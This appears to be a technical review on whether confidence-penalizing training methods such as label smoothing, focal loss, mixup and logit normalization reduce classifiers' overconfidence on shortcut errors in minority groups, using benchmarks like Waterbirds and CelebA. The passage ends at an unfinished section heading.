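# Does confidence-penalizing training reduce overconfidence on minority-group errors?

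## Shortcut errors on minority groups and how confidence in them is measured

Classifiers sort inputs, such as photographs or online comments, into classes. Neural network classifiers also attach a probability to each answer, which people use to decide how far to trust it. This probability is often too high. Several training methods lower it, including label smoothing, confidence penalties, focal loss, mixup and logit normalization, and they often bring a model's average probability closer to its average accuracy. But some of a classifier's worst mistakes occur on small groups of inputs where a cue that worked in training suggests the wrong class. These methods may improve the average without reducing confidence in those mistakes, or may even make the mistakes harder to identify.

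### Shortcuts and groups

A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. The standard example is in the Waterbirds image dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto ocean, lake or forest backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the background predicts the label almost as well as the bird does.

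A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. The training counts come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023).

| Group | Training images | Share of training images on this background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 98.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.6% |
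| Landbird on water | 184 | 14.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 85.2% |

In Waterbirds, the minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, which make up 240 of the 4,795 images. A shortcut error is a wrong prediction on one of these images that follows the shortcut, here the background, such as calling a duck in a forest a landbird. Because there are only two classes, every mistake on a minority image matches the background, even if something else caused it.

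Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds in the test set, so half of the test images belong to minority groups, against 5% in training. They then reweighted their average accuracy to match the training proportions. Without this reweighting, accuracy and calibration scores on the test set give shortcut errors about ten times as much weight.

Three other datasets are common in this literature. One is CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to say whether the person is blond. The shortcut is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. It works mostly in one direction, because being male is strong evidence that a person is not blond (only 2% of the men are), while being female is weak evidence that a person is blond (only 24% of the women are).

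MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model must predict whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are the shortcut, because 76% of the training pairs that contain one are contradictions.

CivilComments is a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity. It exists in several versions. The one LaBonte and colleagues use counts mentions of any of eight identity categories, and comments with such a mention are more likely to be toxic. Another version counts only mentions of Christianity, which are associated with non-toxic comments. Scores from the two versions therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

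Standard training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. It does not use group labels. When Sagawa and colleagues trained image and text networks this way, the networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group. On test data, average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%, respectively. The networks had fitted the rare training examples without learning to classify new ones reliably. A later reproduction, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), also found perfect training accuracy on minority groups and poor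 accuracy on new examples from them.

These baselines depend heavily on the training settings. The worst-group accuracy of Sagawa and colleagues' standard Waterbirds model fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with a much stronger penalty on the size of the weights, and was 6.7% after a single pass through the data. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in all three cases. So a worst-group figure for "standard training" means little without the length of training and the strength of the other regularization.

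Why should a shortcut affect confidence as well as accuracy? Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split the input into core features, which really indicate the label, and an attribute a, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

The shortcut enters through the middle factor. If the attribute is much more common with label y than without it, the factor exceeds one and raises the probability of y. For a waterbird in a forest, it raises the probability of "landbird". If the core features fully determined the label, the factor would equal one for the true label and the background would add nothing. The background can therefore bias the prediction only to the extent that the model fails to capture the bird's core features.

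### Confidence, calibration and calibration error

A classification network outputs one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Confidence is the probability of the class the model predicts, so with two classes it never drops below 50%.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its hit rate: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages over the bins by size:

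ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. The absolute value discards the direction of the mistake. For that one needs the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, positive when the model is too sure of itself.

A model can have a low ECE and still be severely overconfident on a small group. Suppose a model gives 97% confidence to every prediction and is right on 99% of majority examples but only 60% of minority examples, which make up 5% of the data. Its overall accuracy is 97.05%, so its ECE is only 0.05 percentage points, yet its confidence on the minority group exceeds its accuracy there by 37 points. Measuring ECE separately for each group, as *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) does, reveals this gap.

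The numbers in that example are invented, but the conflict occurs in practice. Yang and colleagues compared fourteen rules for choosing among trained models across twelve datasets. Picking the model with the lowest overall ECE was the worst rule for the worst group. Worst-group accuracy was on average 17.9 points lower than with the best available choice, and 20.5 points lower on CelebA.

### Three meanings of "less overconfident"

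Someone who reports that a training method makes a model less overconfident on minority errors could mean three different things.

In the simplest sense, reduced overconfidence means that the model's confidence on shortcut errors went down. This is easy to achieve, and a user learns little from it. If the model above gave 80% to everything instead of 97%, its confidence would drop by 17 points on both shortcut errors and correct answers.

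Another reading is that the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank within the minority group, which at least measures calibration for that group. But the same blanket cut to 80% also shrinks this gap, from 37 points to 20, while making the majority group badly underconfident and raising the overall ECE to 17 points. The gap can also shrink because accuracy improved while confidence stayed the same, so a useful report gives both confidence and accuracy.

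The remaining reading of overconfidence is about whether wrong predictions get lower confidence than correct ones, whatever the absolute values. A common measure of this ranking is AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Lowering confidence without changing the order of the predictions leaves AUROC unchanged.

Confidence can rank errors below correct answers within a group but fail to do so across the whole dataset. Suppose that minority errors all get 90% confidence, correct minority answers all get 95%, and correct majority answers are spread evenly from 60% to 100%. The ranking within the minority group is perfect, but the errors sit above three quarters of the majority's correct answers, so a reviewer who checks the least confident tenth of all cases will find none of them. The reverse can also happen.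 If a training method lowered confidence to 55% on every minority prediction, right or wrong, the reviewer would catch all the minority errors, but the confidence scores still wouldn't separate them from the group's correct answers.

Which of these matters depends on how people use the confidence score. In selective classification, a system answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise hands the case to a person. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. If the person can review only a fixed number of cases, the operator sets the threshold to match, so only the ranking of predictions by confidence matters. The ranking across all data determines how many shortcut errors reach the reviewer, and the ranking within the minority group determines how accurate the remaining automatic answers are for that group. If the threshold is instead fixed at, say, 90%, lower confidence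 sends more cases to the person, but the operator could have achieved the same result with the old model by raising the threshold. The absolute level of confidence matters when someone reads it as a probability, such as a doctor weighing the harm a missed diagnosis would cause.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstaining on uncertain cases and handing them over can widen existing disparities between groups, because uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups.

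One common summary score is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) cites earlier findings that this score favors models that were already accurate before any abstention, and that it can order models differently from AUROC. A training method that raises accuracy may therefore appear to improve the confidence ranking when it hasn't.

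### What standard training does when the model may abstain

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) provide the baseline in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They let networks with standard training abstain below a confidence threshold and measured each group's accuracy as the threshold rose. Their five datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI, the Christianity version of CivilComments, and CheXpert-device, a set of chest X-rays. The X-ray task is to detect fluid around the lung, and the shortcut is a support device such as a chest tube, which is often there because doctors were already treating the fluid. The worst group is patients with fluid but no device, which includes those not yet diagnosed.

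Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets, but worst-group accuracy did not always rise. On CelebA, it fell as the model abstained more, because among blond men the model was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident. On Waterbirds, CivilComments and the X-ray dataset, it sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI, the worst group improved, but less than the next-worst group. Reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. The worst group's error rate therefore went from about one and a half times the next-worst group's to five times.

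To explain this, Jones and colleagues give every prediction a margin. Its size is the model's confidence, rescaled so that a coin-flip prediction has margin zero, and it is positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. Confident errors therefore have large negative margins. A threshold τ removes predictions with margins between −τ and τ, and the accuracy after this step is the share of remaining predictions with margins above τ. In the worst groups, the whole distribution was shifted toward negative margins, with a disproportionate number of confident errors.

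They then prove that, for symmetric distributions that meet a mild condition on shape, which the normal distribution satisfies, raising the threshold can only help if the group's accuracy before abstention is at least 50% and can only hurt if it is lower. When the centre of the distribution lies below zero, the correct answers are in its thin right tail, so removing the answers near zero takes away a larger share of them than of the errors. That fits CelebA, where the worst group starts below 50%. It doesn't cover Waterbirds, whose worst group starts above 50% but has a long left tail of confident errors.

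A group's accuracy can rise but still improve less than it would if the confidence scores worked equally well for every group. To check for this, Jones and colleagues built a group-agnostic reference. At each confidence threshold, it keeps as many correct and as many wrong predictions as the real system does, but picks them at random without regard to group. Suppose the real system keeps 80% of all its correct predictions and 20% of all its wrong ones. For a group with 60 correct and 40 wrong predictions, the reference keeps 48 and 8, an accuracy of 86%. If the real system is less accurate than that in the group, its confidence scores work less well for that group than for the others. For the worst groups, the real systems fell substantially short of the reference.

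If the worst group starts above 50% accuracy, the system can beat the reference only if that group's predictions are denser around zero margin than everyone else's, by at least the ratio of the error rates. With 40% errors in the worst group and 5% elsewhere, they must be at least eight times as dense. If the worst group's margins follow the same smooth, single-peaked distribution as the others' but shifted to the left, the system does no better than the reference at any threshold. Lower accuracy can therefore be enough to produce the disparity, without anything unusual in how the model assigns confidence to minority examples.

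Jones and colleagues also tried models trained with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which uses group labels to minimize the loss of the worst-off group. Before abstention, these models had similar accuracy and margin distributions across groups. Abstention then improved accuracy for the worst group on every dataset, at close to the reference rate. Group DRO is an awkward benchmark for methods that penalize confidence, because this fix changed the model's accuracy on the minority group.

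These models are older (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 for images, BERT for text), and later work has not rerun all five experiments, though some of it bears on the finding. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested two versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP, models that classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. They did no training on Waterbirds, so any reliance on backgrounds came from pretraining. They measured confidence as the difference between the two highest logits, which with two classes ranks images in the same order as softmax confidence. At about 80% coverage, the worst group's error rate was clearly above the group-agnostic reference in five of six combinations of model and text prompt. For OpenAI's CLIP with species names as prompts, the worst group's error rate was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the reference.

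The direction of the effect also fits the earlier theory fairly well. When the prompts were just "waterbird" and "landbird", the worst group's error rate was above 50% for all three models and rose as target coverage dropped from 90% to 70%, for instance from 57.2% to 60.8% for OpenAI's CLIP. With species names, the error rate was well below 50% for all three models and fell over the same drop in coverage, for instance from 30.6% to 24.0% for OpenAI's CLIP.

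Sahoo and colleagues found that confidence was lower for birds on the unusual background even when the prediction was correct. With species prompts, a correct answer on a matching background had higher confidence than a correct answer on a mismatched one 67% to 72% of the time. A human reviewer who checks low-confidence answers therefore sees many minority birds that the model classified correctly, while the minority answers accepted automatically are still unusually error-prone. On NICO++, a dataset of 60 object categories in six settings such as grass or dim light, no setting did clearly worse than the reference, so the pattern is not universal.

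A model can also return a prediction set, which contains every label it considers plausible, with a threshold chosen so that the set contains the true label 90% of the time. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, found that in one setting the sets contained the true label for 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. ("Coverage" in the title means how often the sets contain the true label, and "calibration" means choosing the threshold.) They trace the shortfall to the same source as the disparities under abstention, which is a single threshold applied to two different distributions of scores. Using a separate threshold for each group closed most of the gap without retraining, but this requires knowing or predicting which group an image belongs to.

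## How five training methods lower a classifier's confidence

Under standard training, a classifier's confidence keeps rising on examples it already gets right. In a two-class problem, the probability p of the true class depends only on the gap d between its logit and the other class's logit, through the sigmoid function p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). The cross-entropy loss on the example is −log p, and its slope with respect to d is −(1 − p). This slope shrinks as p approaches one but never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. Multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than one widens the gap on every correctly classified example at once. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, point out that this raises confidence without changing any predicted class. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating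 Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, tracked the loss while training ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Late in training, the loss kept falling on test images that the network classified correctly but rose on those it got wrong, because the network was growing more confident in its mistakes too.

The five methods interfere with this process at different points. Their original calibration results date from 2019 to 2022 and come from networks that are small by current standards. These results are averages over whole test sets, with no breakdown by group.

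Temperature scaling is a useful baseline for all five methods. It divides every logit of a trained model by one constant, chosen on held-out data, and often removes most of the average calibration error. With two classes, it also leaves the order of the predictions unchanged, so it shrinks confidence uniformly. If a training method only matches temperature scaling on average calibration, that isn't evidence that it has any particular effect on shortcut errors.

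### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the target. It mixes the label with an even split over all K classes:

target_k = (1 − α) · y_k + α / K

where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The loss is still cross-entropy, and its slope with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target. With two classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05, so the loss is lowest at 95% confidence, which is a logit gap of about 2.9. Above that point the slope changes sign and training pulls the confidence back down. On an example that the model gets badly wrong, little changes: if the true class has a probability of only 5%, the push toward it is 0.90 instead of 0.95.

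The same α can give different targets in different papers. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) uses the formula above. Mukhoti and colleagues spread α over the wrong classes only, so with two classes their α = 0.05 gives the same 95% target. The target also depends on the number of classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the formula above gives a target of 91%.

Müller and colleagues showed that label smoothing improves average calibration. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, ECE fell from 15.0 to 2.4 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, it fell from 7.1 to 3.5, and on English-to-German translation from 5.6 to 1.9. Temperature scaling of models trained without label smoothing gave slightly lower ECE in all three cases, at 2.1, 2.2 and 1.8 points. On translation, label smoothing improved ECE but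 worsened cross-entropy on new data.

Label smoothing has two side effects that bear on shortcut errors. It pulls training examples of the same class into tighter clusters in the network's features, and it can damage the ranking of errors. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing changes the order of real networks' predictions, although a network that fitted the softened targets perfectly would preserve it.

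### The entropy-based confidence penalty

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, left the targets alone and added a term to the loss. The term uses entropy, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same. The loss for an example with true class y is

−log p_y − β · H

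where β sets the strength of the penalty. With two classes, the slope with respect to the logit gap works out to (1 − p)(β · p · d − 1), which is zero when d = 1/(βp). For β = 1 the solution is p ≈ 0.78, so the loss is lowest at 78% confidence even if the label is certain.

That optimal confidence depends heavily on the penalty's weight, β. A weight of 0.36 gives about 95%, the same as label smoothing at 0.1, while a weight of 0.1 gives 99.995%, which hardly restricts the model. Pereyra and colleagues found that the best weight was 1.0 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 for language modeling. Readers therefore need to know the weight to judge how much a confidence penalty restricted a model.

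The penalty is closely related to label smoothing. Both add a term for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted distribution and a uniform one, but they take it in opposite directions, which matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. Label smoothing's term grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero, while the penalty's term stays bounded and its pull fades at extreme confidence. At 99.9% confidence with two classes, the slope pulling the logit gap down is 0.049 for label smoothing at 0.1 but only 0.006 for an entropy penalty of weight 1. The penalty therefore does little to correct an example that is already extremely confident, even though the penalized loss is lowest at a much lower confidence.

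Pereyra and colleagues also describe a version that penalizes only predictions whose entropy is below a threshold. It trained faster in early trials, but they mostly used the version without a threshold.

They aimed to improve accuracy, and the gains were small. The error rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 7.04% to 6.77%. Two years later, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) measured the penalty's effect on calibration in *On Mixup Training*, where they used it as a comparison method with a weight of 0.1. The penalty generally improved calibration over standard training, though usually by less than mixup did.

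### Focal loss

Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already fits well. It was first a loss for detecting objects in images. For an example whose true class has probability p, it is

−(1 − p)^γ · log p

With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ · p · (1 − p)^(γ−1) · log p

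For γ = 3, the factor is about 1.29 at p = 0.1, 0.38 at p = 0.5 and 0.004 at p = 0.9. Badly fitted examples, with p below about 0.25, get a somewhat larger gradient than under cross-entropy, and well-fitted examples get almost none.

Focal loss does not cap confidence when the label is certain. The loss reaches zero only at p = 1, so with enough training the confidence can still approach 100%, though very slowly.

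Mixed labels are a different matter. Suppose that examples which look the same to the model belong to class A 95% of the time and to class B otherwise. Cross-entropy is then lowest at an output of 95%, but focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest at 69%. Even if class A is right 99% of the time, the best output is only 78%. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that with two classes the best output is always less extreme than the true probability, unless the label is certain or the classes are equally likely. They also give a formula that undoes the distortion. For two classes, an output q corresponds to a true probability of

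η = h(q) / (h(q) + h(1 − q)), where h(q) = q / g(q, γ)

The correction needs no extra data, but it is exact only if the model has really reached the minimum of the expected loss.

In the original image experiments, Mukhoti and colleagues used focal loss with γ = 3 to cut the ECE of ResNet-50 from 17.5 to 5.1 points on CIFAR-100 and from 4.4 to 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with cross-entropy. After temperature scaling of both models, focal loss still had the lower ECE on CIFAR-100 (2.0 against 3.4 points), but the two tied on CIFAR-10 at 1.4. On their one two-class task, classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, focal loss made ECE worse, at 16.1 points against 7.4 for cross-entropy. The best temperature for the focal-loss model on that task was 0.5, which doubles the logits, so the model was underconfident. The theory predicts underconfidence with two classes, which matters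 here because Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments are all two-class tasks.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that focal loss improves calibration when its underconfidence cancels the overconfidence from overfitting. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. The best γ was 0 for a small network, 1 for a larger one and 2 for the largest, and it rose to 3 when they trained the largest on a tenth of the data. Cross-entropy gave better calibration than uncorrected focal loss on most of 30 other datasets.

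### Mixup

Mixup trains on blends of two randomly chosen examples, i and j, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λ · x_i + (1 − λ) · x_j

ỹ = λ · y_i + (1 − λ) · y_j

The mixing share λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution for each blend. When α is small, λ is usually close to 0 or 1, so one image dominates. At α = 1, every share is equally likely.

When mixup blends 70% of a waterbird photo with 30% of a landbird photo, the loss is lowest if the model gives "waterbird" a 70% probability. If both photos show the same kind of bird, the target remains 100%. In the Waterbirds training set, 77% of the images show landbirds, so about 64% of random pairs share a label and mixup softens the target for only about a third of pairs. Mixup has no fixed cap like label smoothing's 95%. Instead, training on blends close to an unblended image restrains the model's confidence on that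 image.

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested mixup on several image datasets, including ImageNet, and on three text datasets. For text, they blended the numerical representations of the words, since raw text cannot be blended meaningfully. Mixup improved calibration over standard training on every dataset. On ImageNet, it gave better calibration than label smoothing with the deeper of two networks but not with the other.

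They also tested whether the benefit came from the extra images or the softer labels. When they blended the images but kept the hard label of whichever image had the larger share, the calibration benefit disappeared. The benefit therefore depends on blending the labels too, so mixup works partly as a form of label smoothing.

ECE was lowest when α, which controls the strength of the blending, was between 0.2 and 0.4. Above that range, ECE got worse because the model became underconfident. A score that counts only overconfidence kept improving as α rose, so choosing a model by that score alone would have led to worse calibration.

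Combining methods can also lower confidence too far. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Confidence Calibration in Deep Learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured an ECE of 3.6 points for standard training, 2.9 for mixup and 1.2 for focal loss. When they combined mixup and focal loss, the ECE was 27.9 points. Accuracy was still 93%, so the network's average confidence must have been around 65%. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.8 points for standard training, 0.7 for focal loss and 1.6 for mixup, so mixup was then worse calibrated than standard training.

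### Logit normalization in training

Logit normalization in training (LogitNorm) removes the incentive to make logits longer. It treats the logits as a vector f with length ‖f‖, the square root of the sum of their squares, and divides by that length before applying the softmax:

loss = −log softmax(f / (τ‖f‖))_y

The constant τ sets the scale of the normalized logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten no longer changes the loss, so the model can lower it only by changing the logits' sizes relative to one another. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, had already tried this loss on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.8%. Wei and colleagues named it LogitNorm and used it to restrain confidence.

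With two classes, the cap is easy to work out. The two logits of a vector of length one can differ by at most √2, so confidence in the normalized logits cannot exceed sigmoid(√2/τ). For τ = 1 this is about 80%, and for τ = 0.5 about 94%. (The general bound that Wei and colleagues prove is looser and would allow 88% for τ = 1.)

In practice they used much smaller values of τ. By their bound, the loss can never fall below about 0.80 with ten classes and τ = 1, which makes training difficult. At their CIFAR-10 default of τ = 0.04, the two-class cap differs from 100% only in the sixteenth decimal place, so confidence is limited by the short raw logit vectors. These vectors had an average length of 1.5 on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 12.8 under cross-entropy.

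LogitNorm was designed mainly to detect inputs from classes the model had never seen. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar test images, a cross-entropy model trained on CIFAR-10 also accepted 49.5% of the unfamiliar ones, while a LogitNorm model accepted 15.7%. Wei and colleagues also tested a plain penalty on the length of the logits. It made the logits short for familiar and unfamiliar images alike (1.9 and 1.7), and detection was worse than with cross-entropy. With LogitNorm the lengths were 1.5 and 0.5, so confidence dropped much further on the unfamiliar images. A training method can therefore lower confidence selectively, at least for unfamiliar inputs. A waterbird in a forest is a harder case, because both the bird and the forest are familiar.

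### How logit scaling at test time changes LogitNorm's calibration

A LogitNorm model is trained on normalized logits, but its users can compute confidence from the raw logits, from the normalized ones or after temperature scaling, and the choice strongly affects measured calibration. Using raw logits at test time, Wei and colleagues found an ECE of 67.0 points on CIFAR-10, against 3.2 for cross-entropy. The LogitNorm model was about 95% accurate, so its average confidence was only about 28%. Its confidence was low because its logit vectors were short. With ten classes and a length of 1.5, confidence cannot exceed about 35%. After temperature scaling, LogitNorm had the lower ECE, at 0.41 points against 0.66 for cross-entropy. Wei and colleagues base their claim of better calibration on this second comparison.

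In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended LogitNorm to divide the logits by an average distance instead of by their length. Their method measures how far the input's features in the last layer before the logits lie from the boundary between the predicted class and each other class, then averages these distances. They made this change because LogitNorm concentrated the features in a few directions and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.1% to 94.3% in their shorter training runs. To separate the effect of the training loss from that of the scaling at test time, they scored each trained model with all three kinds of scaling.

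| Logits used at test time | ECE after cross-entropy training | ECE after LogitNorm training | ECE after extended logit normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 3.3 | 58.7 | 26.7 |
| Divided by τ × length | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Divided by boundary distance | 23.3 | 52.3 | 1.8 |

Each model was best calibrated with the scaling used in its own training. Ding and colleagues write that their method has the lowest error under every scaling, but in their own figures cross-entropy is far better on raw logits, and LogitNorm is slightly better when the logits are divided by τ times their length. An ECE for a LogitNorm model means little unless the authors say how they scaled the logits.

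With two classes, the scaling can change the ranking of predictions. Suppose one image has logits 3 and 1, and another has 0.5 and −0.5. Softmax on the raw logits gives the first 88% confidence and the second 73%. After normalization with τ = 1, the first has 65% and the second 80%. The order changes because softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, while the length of the logit vector also depends on their average. If the two logits always added up to zero, every image would have the maximum confidence, so the scores couldn't be used to rank predictions.

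In two-class tasks, there is only one decision boundary, and an input's distance to it is proportional to the logit gap. Extended logit normalization divides one by the other, which gives every input the same confidence, so its good result on ten classes does not carry over to Waterbirds or CelebA. A user would have to rank the predictions by the raw logits instead.

### Normalizing the logits of a finished model

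Logit normalization after training differs from LogitNorm, which changes the model's weights and possibly its predictions and features. Normalization after training divides the logits of a finished model, trained with any loss, by their length to obtain a new confidence score. The weights and predicted classes stay the same.

Logit normalization after training also differs from temperature scaling because it divides each input's logits by a different number, so it can move errors up or down the confidence ranking. Xia and colleagues apply it to models trained with label smoothing, to repair the ranking that label smoothing has damaged. Since it can be used to undo effects of restraining confidence during training, good results for it are not evidence for the kind of logit normalization that restrains confidence during training, or the reverse.

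### The five methods on a background shortcut

To see how these losses affect a classifier that relies on a shortcut, suppose it can see only the background. In the Waterbirds training set, 98.4% of the images with a land background show landbirds, so the classifier's best prediction for such an image is "landbird". The table gives the confidence that minimizes each loss for that background, for a label that is certain, and for a weaker shortcut that is right 80% of the time.

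| Loss, two classes | Certain label | Land background (98.4% landbirds) | Shortcut right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 95% | 94% | 77% |
| Entropy penalty, β = 1 | 78% | 77% | 66% |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 100% | 76% | 59% |
| LogitNorm, τ = 1, normalized logits | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Mixup has no row because its effect depends on which other images training blends in. LogitNorm at its default τ of 0.04 would have the same values as cross-entropy.

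In this example, the classifier cannot distinguish a waterbird on land from a landbird on land, so it labels both "landbird" with the same confidence, shown in the middle column. An entropy penalty of weight 1 lowers confidence in both the wrong answer and the right one from 98% to 77%. Unlike the other methods, LogitNorm with τ = 1 leaves confidence below 80% unchanged and caps anything higher at 80%, so confidence no longer separates a certain label from a strong shortcut.

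Real networks pick up at least some information about the bird, and Sagawa and colleagues found that these networks fit nearly all their training images, including the minority ones. For those images, the column for certain labels better describes the training target. The network's output for a new waterbird on land depends on how much the network has learned about birds, which the loss function alone does not determine.

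### Where each method intervenes

None of the five methods uses group labels, so they can treat a waterbird on land differently from a waterbird on water only because the image looks different or the model fits it less well.

| Method | What it acts on | What it changes | Uses group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | The label of every training example | Targets | No |
| Entropy-based confidence penalty | The entropy of every prediction | None of inputs, targets, example weights or logits; it adds a term to the loss | No |
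| Focal loss | The loss of each example, according to how well the model fits it | Example weights | No |
| Mixup | Random pairs of training examples | Inputs and targets | No |
| LogitNorm | The length of the logit vector | Logits, inside the training loss | No |

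## The view that lower confidence also benefits minority groups

Limiting confidence could help minority groups, even without group labels, by changing which features a network relies on. On this view, a network becomes extremely confident on majority images largely by relying more on the shortcut, so limiting its confidence also limits that reliance. The network should then make fewer shortcut errors and be less confident in those that remain.

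### How a limit on confidence could weaken a shortcut

Suppose a classifier of bird images adds up two pieces of evidence. The bird contributes b to the logit gap in favor of the true class. The habitat behind it contributes h if it matches the bird and −h if it doesn't. The gap is b + h on a majority image and b − h on a minority image. Under cross-entropy, each image pushes its own gap up with strength 1 − p, where p is the classifier's probability for the true class. Majority images therefore raise both b and h, while minority images raise b and lower h. With 95 majority images for every 5 minority ones, h grows quickly at first.

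As the network fits the majority images, they push h up less, and the minority images could bring it back down. But networks with standard training also fit nearly all their minority training images, and can do so using details specific to each image. After that, almost nothing counteracts the shortcut, and a larger h still lowers the loss on the majority.

A loss that is lowest at some confidence below 100% removes this incentive. Under label smoothing with α = 0.1 and two classes, the loss on a majority image starts to rise once confidence passes 95%, so a larger h no longer lowers it. Training on minority images below that level still raises b and lowers h. If both kinds of image end at the same gap t, then b + h = b − h = t, which requires h = 0. The same reasoning applies to the entropy-based penalty because its loss is also lowest at a confidence below 100%.

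Focal loss has no such limit when the label is certain, but its example weights could have a similar effect. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on 95 majority images and 0.1 on 5 minority images. Under cross-entropy, the majority's total gradient is 95 × 0.1 = 9.5 and the minority's is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, so the minority contributes 32% of the total. Focal loss with γ = 3 multiplies the majority's gradient by 0.004 and the minority's by 1.29, which raises the minority's share to over 99%.

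This advantage lasts only until the network has memorized the minority training images, because focal loss then gives them almost no weight either. The best γ may also differ between kinds of example. *AdaFocal* (2022) reports that γ = 4 gave a CIFAR-10 network its lowest overall calibration error, but that other values were better in particular confidence ranges. A γ chosen for average calibration may therefore be wrong for the confidence range where shortcut errors fall.

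*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) provides indirect evidence for the weighting argument. Its method retrains the last layer of a standard network on held-out data, with more weight on examples where the network gave the true label a low probability. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.6% for the standard network, 72.3% with the weakest weighting and 84.4% with a stronger one. On CelebA, it rose from 47.2% to 81.1%, then fell to 61.0% as the weighting became stronger still. Giving poorly fitted examples more weight can clearly help, but the network had not memorized the held-out examples used here, whereas it can memorize the examples that focal loss reweights.

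Standard training also shifts the gradient toward minority examples, even without a confidence penalty. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) analyzes an idealized network with separate parts for core and shortcut features. The gradient from correctly classified majority examples vanishes as their margins grow, while the gradient from misclassified minority examples persists. In another simplified model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives that margin growth slows faster on majority examples than on comparable minority ones. Because the majority's gradient shrinks anyway, a penalty has to shrink it early enough, or strongly enough, for the network to learn the core features before it memorizes the minority examples.

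### Gradient starvation and spectral decoupling

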